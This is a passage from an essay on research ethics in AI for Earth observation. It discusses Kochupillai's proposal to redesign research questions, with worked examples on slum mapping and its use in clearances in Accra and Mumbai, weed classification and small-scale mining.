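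However, the basic check doesn't depend on the imagery. Tuia and colleagues explain it without mentioning Skanda. An interest in intentions isn't especially Eastern either, since Kant, the best-known duty-based philosopher in the West, judged acts largely by the will behind them. In the 2025 recommendations, Kochupillai and her co-authors use the language of virtue ethics to ask scientists to examine themselves, without referring to yoga. The imagery may well help some people remember the method, and others can leave it out.

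### Scoring the model instead

In *Ethical Framework to Assess and Quantify the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, Paolanti, Tiribelli and colleagues (2024) instead break trustworthiness down into accuracy, reliability, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability, and attach measurable criteria to these. They demonstrate the framework on an existing model that classifies remote-sensing data. They draw on guidance from the European Commission, UNESCO and the UN, and want to help non-experts, such as officials choosing a technique for mapping urban areas.

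Scores are easier for an outsider to check than a researcher's account of their own intentions, and they make it possible to compare models. For the building map, a fairness score could show that the model does worse in informal districts, but only after the team had chosen the categories and trained the model. A model that identifies mosques equally well in every district could still get an excellent score. Paolanti and colleagues say that the tool should complement human assessment, not replace it. A team could reasonably use Kochupillai's questions before collecting data and the scores once it has a model.

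### What she asks of journals and institutions

Scientists won't use either tool much if they have no reason to spend time on it. In the BMBF interview, Kochupillai asks journals to demand papers on ethics and institute directors to make the subject a priority. The 2022 article ends with recommendations for institutions that want to support ethically mindful work.

Kochupillai is right to look at incentives. Payne and Donovan found that academic pressures and shortages of time and money sometimes lead well-meaning researchers to publish without consulting people in the country concerned, particularly after a disaster. But special papers on ethics could leave ordinary methods papers unchanged. Journals might do more good by asking every team that submits a methods paper to state what the work was for and what they changed as a result.

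Funders may have more influence than journals because they get involved before the work begins. Cleverley and colleagues suggest that funders require projects to involve affected communities in checking data and designing models. Kochupillai also wants closer work with other disciplines. She points out that the European Union's turn towards sustainable farming requires the AI4EO team to ask a different type of research question, and that the team needs agroecologists to help.

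EO College already offers training through *Identifying Ethical Issues and Opportunities in AI4EO Research*, a three-video lesson in a longer online course. Kochupillai presents the lesson, which moves from basic ethical terms to a case study on labelling slums and introduces both Western and Eastern theories. Tuia and colleagues call for whole curricula on applying ethics in day-to-day research. Payne and Donovan also recommend training, including on how to decolonise geohazard research. This training would change what researchers do after an earthquake only if their institutions also gave them the time and money to work with people in the affected country.

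## Redesigning research on slums, farm weeds and small-scale mining

Kochupillai's main practical claim is that some dilemmas in AI4EO become easier when a team changes its research question. In the 2022 article, Kochupillai and colleagues use examples from four research fields to show how scientists can redesign questions about problems that otherwise resemble dilemmas "with no win-win solution in sight".

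Her most frequent example is slum mapping. A team that asks where a city's slums are seems to have two bad options. Publishing the map may expose residents to stigma or eviction, and withholding it may let the city keep ignoring them. If the team instead asks where a new water pipe would reach the most people, it may be able to help without publishing any neighbourhood's outline. Kochupillai and Taubenböck wrote their 2023 paper to get EO scientists to consider such changes.

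### Recognising a slum from above

A slum is, roughly, an urban area without basic services or adequate housing. Satellite images mostly show its roofs and streets. *The Scope of Earth-Observation to Improve the Consistency of the SDG Slum Indicator* (Kuffer, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual visual signs: small buildings packed closely together and facing different ways, irregular lanes and little greenery.

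The United Nations defines slums mainly by things that satellite images don't show directly, such as access to water and toilets, overcrowding and secure tenure. A model therefore finds places that look like slums but may not meet the definition. For *Spatio-temporal slum mapping at citywide scale using high-resolution images* (2020), Owusu visited blocks in Accra, Ghana, where a model's predictions had been uncertain. Some were old towns with a slum-like layout. Others were slums that had since been regularised, which suggests that a neighbourhood can improve a good deal and still look much the same from above.

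### Why people want the maps

About a billion people live in such areas, and official figures miss many of them. Kuffer and colleagues report that the state slum board recognised 597 slums in Bangalore, while a local organisation mapped more than 1,500. Most of the slums the board missed were small. The census put the population of Dharavi, Mumbai's largest slum, at around 300,000, while an estimate combining satellite and ground data put it at 500,000.

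Some of the undercounting is deliberate. Official recognition entitles an Indian slum to basic upgrading, and some cities have stopped recognising slums because they can't pay for the work.

The best argument against simply refusing to map slums is that governments can't allocate resources properly without reliable counts, as Abascal, Georganos and colleagues argue in *Making Urban Slum Population Visible*. Their pilot project in Nairobi combined satellite images with data they collected on the ground with slum residents to estimate how many people lived in each square of a grid. Residents can also use maps to defend themselves. Kuffer and colleagues consider information on the location and growth of settlements essential for communities facing eviction, which usually don't have it.

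### How an accurate label can do harm

Tuia and colleagues warn that even an accurate slum label can stigmatise residents or lead to their removal from their homes. They have little chance to object. *Deep Learning for Slum Mapping in Remote Sensing Images* (2024), a review of the field, points out that residents haven't consented to the research and often don't know about it.

A label can also outlast the conditions that justified it. In November 2026 the Bombay High Court removed the slum designation from two plots in Mumbai. Pandharipande reports in *Bombay HC Removes 'Slum' Tag From Two Saki Naka Plots* that officials had declared them a slum because they lacked toilets and other amenities, and that the petitioners said the toilets had since been built. The court observed that nobody had treated the land as a slum for about 34 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Not treated as a slum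 for about 34 years* (2026). This was an official designation rather than a satellite map, but a published dataset could easily have the same problem, because other people copy it and the copies stay the same when the neighbourhood changes.

### When most of the flagged blocks are wrong

A slum map can score very well and still be wrong about most of the places it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city has 10,000 blocks, of which 500 are slums, and a model finds 90% of the slums but wrongly flags 5% of the other blocks. It would flag 450 slum blocks and 475 blocks that are not slums.

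| | Flagged as slum | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slum | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not a slum | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 450 + 9,025 = 9,475 blocks correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%. A model that never flagged anything would score 95%. Of the 925 blocks the model flags, 475, or 51%, aren't slums, because there are so many ordinary blocks that 5% of them outnumber the slums it finds.

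Published accuracies are often close to this figure. *Deep Learning for Slum Mapping in Remote Sensing Images*, for example, lists one model at 93.79%. A reader can't tell from the accuracy alone whether half of that model's flags were wrong, because the share of wrong flags also depends on how common slums were in the test and which kind of mistake the model made.

Of the six duties, honesty and integrity require the team to report how many flags are wrong and where the model is unsure. Fairness matters because the errors probably won't be spread evenly. If the model behaves as Owusu's did in Accra, old towns and improved slums may get many of the wrong flags, while the 50 missed slums may be the small ones that are also missing from official counts. Responsibility means somebody should visit a block before anyone acts on its label.

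How much the errors matter depends on who uses the map. A charity that sends surveyors to all 925 blocks wastes 475 visits but finds 450 slums, and it might accept more false flags to find the 50 that the map missed. A demolition department using the same list would threaten homes in 475 blocks that aren't slums. A team can't choose a sensible balance between false flags and missed slums until it knows what the map is for, which is a good technical reason to settle the purpose early.

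### From finding slums to helping residents

Tuia and colleagues apply the intention-based approach to this case. They presume that the researchers want to improve living conditions in crowded urban areas. If so, labelling an area a slum does little by itself to help, and the team should look for "more constructive labelling" or a research design that goes beyond labels. They argue that fairness applies when a team chooses its research question, well before it labels any images.

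*Geo-Information Harvesting from Social Media Data* (2022), a survey of research that combines social media with satellite data, gives one version of constructive labelling, in which labels help direct government money to poorer areas. Another would be to label a need that somebody can meet, such as drainage on a street that lacks it. The invented questions below show how much the choice of what to label can change what a team publishes.

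| Research question | What the team publishes | How it could still hurt residents |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the slums? | The outline of every settlement | The city gets a list of places to clear |
| Which homes will flood in a heavy monsoon? | A flood map of the whole city | Officials declare the homes unsafe and order people out |
| How many people lack a water tap nearby? | Totals for large grid squares | An undercount becomes an excuse not to lay pipes |
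| Where could the city build cheap housing near jobs? | A list of vacant public sites | Officials use the new housing to justify clearing the old |

All the redesigned questions seem better than the first, though none is harmless, and they still require finding people. To plan a water pipe, for example, the team has to know which homes lack water, so it may build something very like a slum detector. But it can keep the resulting map layer private and publish only what the water company needs.

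Residents may well choose better questions than researchers. *Deep Learning for Slum Mapping in Remote Sensing Images* describes a study that used votes by slum residents to model how deprived they perceive places to be. Social media would be a poor substitute for asking residents, because fewer people tweet from areas that look like slums.

Like Kochupillai, Monika Kuffer, who has co-written many slum-mapping studies, has questioned the field's priorities. In a workshop talk summarised by ÖFSE (2020), an Austrian development research foundation, she asked, "Is current research asking the right questions?"

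### Who wants slum maps in Accra

Interviews in Ghana's Greater Accra region suggest that presuming good intentions is risky. Owusu, Kuffer and colleagues (2021) asked potential users of slum data what they wanted it for. Charities and research institutions wanted it for projects to help the poor, but most government institutions wanted it for slum eradication. Eradication here seems more likely to mean clearance than better housing on the same site, because Owusu and colleagues contrast it with helping the poor.

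They also found that potential users knew little about how machine learning produces the maps. An official who doesn't know this is unlikely to ask how many of the blocks were flagged wrongly.

Owusu and colleagues responded with a guide to sharing slum data rather than a call to end mapping. The experts interviewed for Owusu's 2020 thesis also favoured making the information public, though they raised ethical concerns. In a related 2021 study, *Towards user-driven earth observation-based slum mapping*, Owusu, Kuffer and colleagues built a map of Accra around users' requirements, local knowledge and ethical concerns, with an overall accuracy of 84%. This is close to the kind of research Kochupillai wants. But if most government users want to eradicate slums, a map that meets users' needs could help with that too, so researchers still have to decide whose needs count.

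### Satellite images and clearances in India

In India, officials already use satellite images against slum residents. *Seeing Settlements from Space* (Krishnan, 2025) draws on tender documents, internal communications, images, and interviews with government officers and remote-sensing experts. In Mumbai, a family displaced by a development project can get another home only if it can prove that it lived at its address before a cut-off date, which is the start of either 2000 or 2011, depending on the terms. Checking documents and settling disputes can take years, so officials have used old satellite images to argue that a settlement didn't exist before the cut-off date. This lets them clear the land faster and rehouse fewer people.

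In 2021 the city asked for proposals to automate this. The planned system uses images from every fifth year between 1995 and 2015, and from every year after that. Its software picks out settlements and individual dwellings, compares them across years and flags changes for the department that removes encroachments.

Gaps between images can hide whether a family met the cut-off. Suppose the 2010 image dates from March and a family built its home that June. The family meets the 2011 cut-off, but the 2010 image shows empty ground and the next one is from 2015. Krishnan describes other problems too. Images from the 1990s are much coarser than recent ones, tall buildings can hide homes, and a family that replaces its roof after a fire may show up as a change. The city doesn't share the exact images with residents, so they can't check them.

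The technology also affected whom the city pursued. Officials first wanted to find all unauthorised construction, including extra floors and homes used as shops. Flat images can't show these, so the project narrowed to "illegal encroachments". This in effect made people who added illegal floors to apartment buildings harder to catch than people living in shacks.

Krishnan openly opposes these clearances and doesn't estimate how many families have lost homes because of errors, but the account is still good evidence that the danger is real. Mumbai went further in July 2026, when its council told the administration to develop an AI system for detecting illegal construction, according to Bhujbal in *BMC Approves AI, Drone, Satellite Tech To Detect Illegal Constructions And Encroachments*. The plan includes drones and covers extra floors, so it may spread the burden more evenly.

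### Can a researcher control later use?

Redesigning the research would mostly not prevent slum clearances. Academics and the UN began mapping slums from space in the late 1980s, partly because official data left them out, but Indian officials later used satellite images to clear slums. A city can also buy its own images and hire contractors, whatever question a university chooses to study.

The same system often serves both purposes. Bhagwat's *Mumbai SRA Floats Tender For High-Resolution Satellite Imagery To Strengthen Slum Monitoring* reports that Mumbai's slum authority sought new satellite images in June 2026 for a platform called Netram. Officials intend to use the images both to oversee rehousing projects and to catch new slum structures early. A researcher who improved the system for the first purpose would probably improve it for the second.

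*Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (2024) suggests licensing data for specific purposes, which could help a little. A licence might restrain a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, but few university teams would sue a city government. Licensing the data also wouldn't stop anyone from copying the method.

Government policy can matter more than any choice a researcher makes. Delhi used to offer rehousing only to residents of settlements that existed by the start of 2015. In June 2026 it moved the cutoff to 1 January 2025, according to IANS's *Delhi govt to rehabilitate residents of all slums* (2026). Images that show empty ground in 2014 and homes in 2020 would have counted against the residents under the old rule but support their claim under the new one.

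Redesigning the research question is still worthwhile because it determines what data a team hands over ready to use. Outlines of individual dwellings are far more useful for evicting a particular family than population totals for large grid squares. Krishnan also proposes a redesign, which would use old images to learn how cities grow and to plan public housing. A team that knows its government wants to clear slums should probably go further and, before starting work, agree with residents' groups on what it will release.

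### Weeds

Kochupillai applies the same criticism to research on farm weeds and small-scale mining in her 2025 chapter. She argues that narrow framing in both cases neglects the balance between environmental, social and economic goals.

Research on weeds usually tries to locate them so that a farmer can remove them. A farmer who knows which patches to spray may use much less herbicide than one who sprays the whole field. But when the only labels are "crop" and "weed", the model classifies every plant other than the crop as a problem.

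Agroecology, by contrast, treats a farm as an ecosystem. In this view, a weed is often just a plant that quickly colonises disturbed ground, so its arrival may be a sign of how the farmer treats the soil. Some weeds are also useful. Down To Earth's *Rethinking language biases would enable us to look more holistically* describes two researchers in Karnataka, in southern India, who test whether plants considered weeds can repel pests on coffee and spice plantations.

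A better question might be which plants reduce the harvest enough to be worth removing, and what the soil and insects would lose without the others. The team would need to label plants by species or function. Satellite images are usually too coarse for this, so the team would probably need drones, field visits and an agroecologist. Farmers would still have to remove some weeds, because a few species can ruin a crop.

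### Small-scale mining

Artisanal and small-scale miners work by hand or with simple equipment, often without a licence. The pits they dig, the forest they clear and the rivers they muddy can show up clearly in satellite images. The obvious use of these images is to find illegal mines and measure how fast they are spreading, so that police can be sent to them.

This leaves out the people who depend on mining for a living. An image can't show whether a miner could get a licence, or what the miner's family would live on if the mine closed. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* gives a similar example from farming. One study attributed 97% of deforestation in Africa to small-scale farming, which sounds as if poor farmers are to blame. But commercial farms are growing quickly in some regions, export crops such as cocoa are playing a larger part, and many people need the land for food and work.

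In the spirit of Kochupillai's redesign, a team could ask which mines threaten drinking water and where miners could work legally with less damage. To find out, it would have to consult miners and people downstream as well as study the images. The findings might lead to licences and cleaner equipment at some sites and closure at others.

The redesign can do less for small-scale mining than for slums, because a mine may directly harm other people. If mercury from a gold mine is poisoning a village's water, the villagers need to know quickly where it comes from. The narrow question is then the right one to ask first, even if the miners lose their income as a result.
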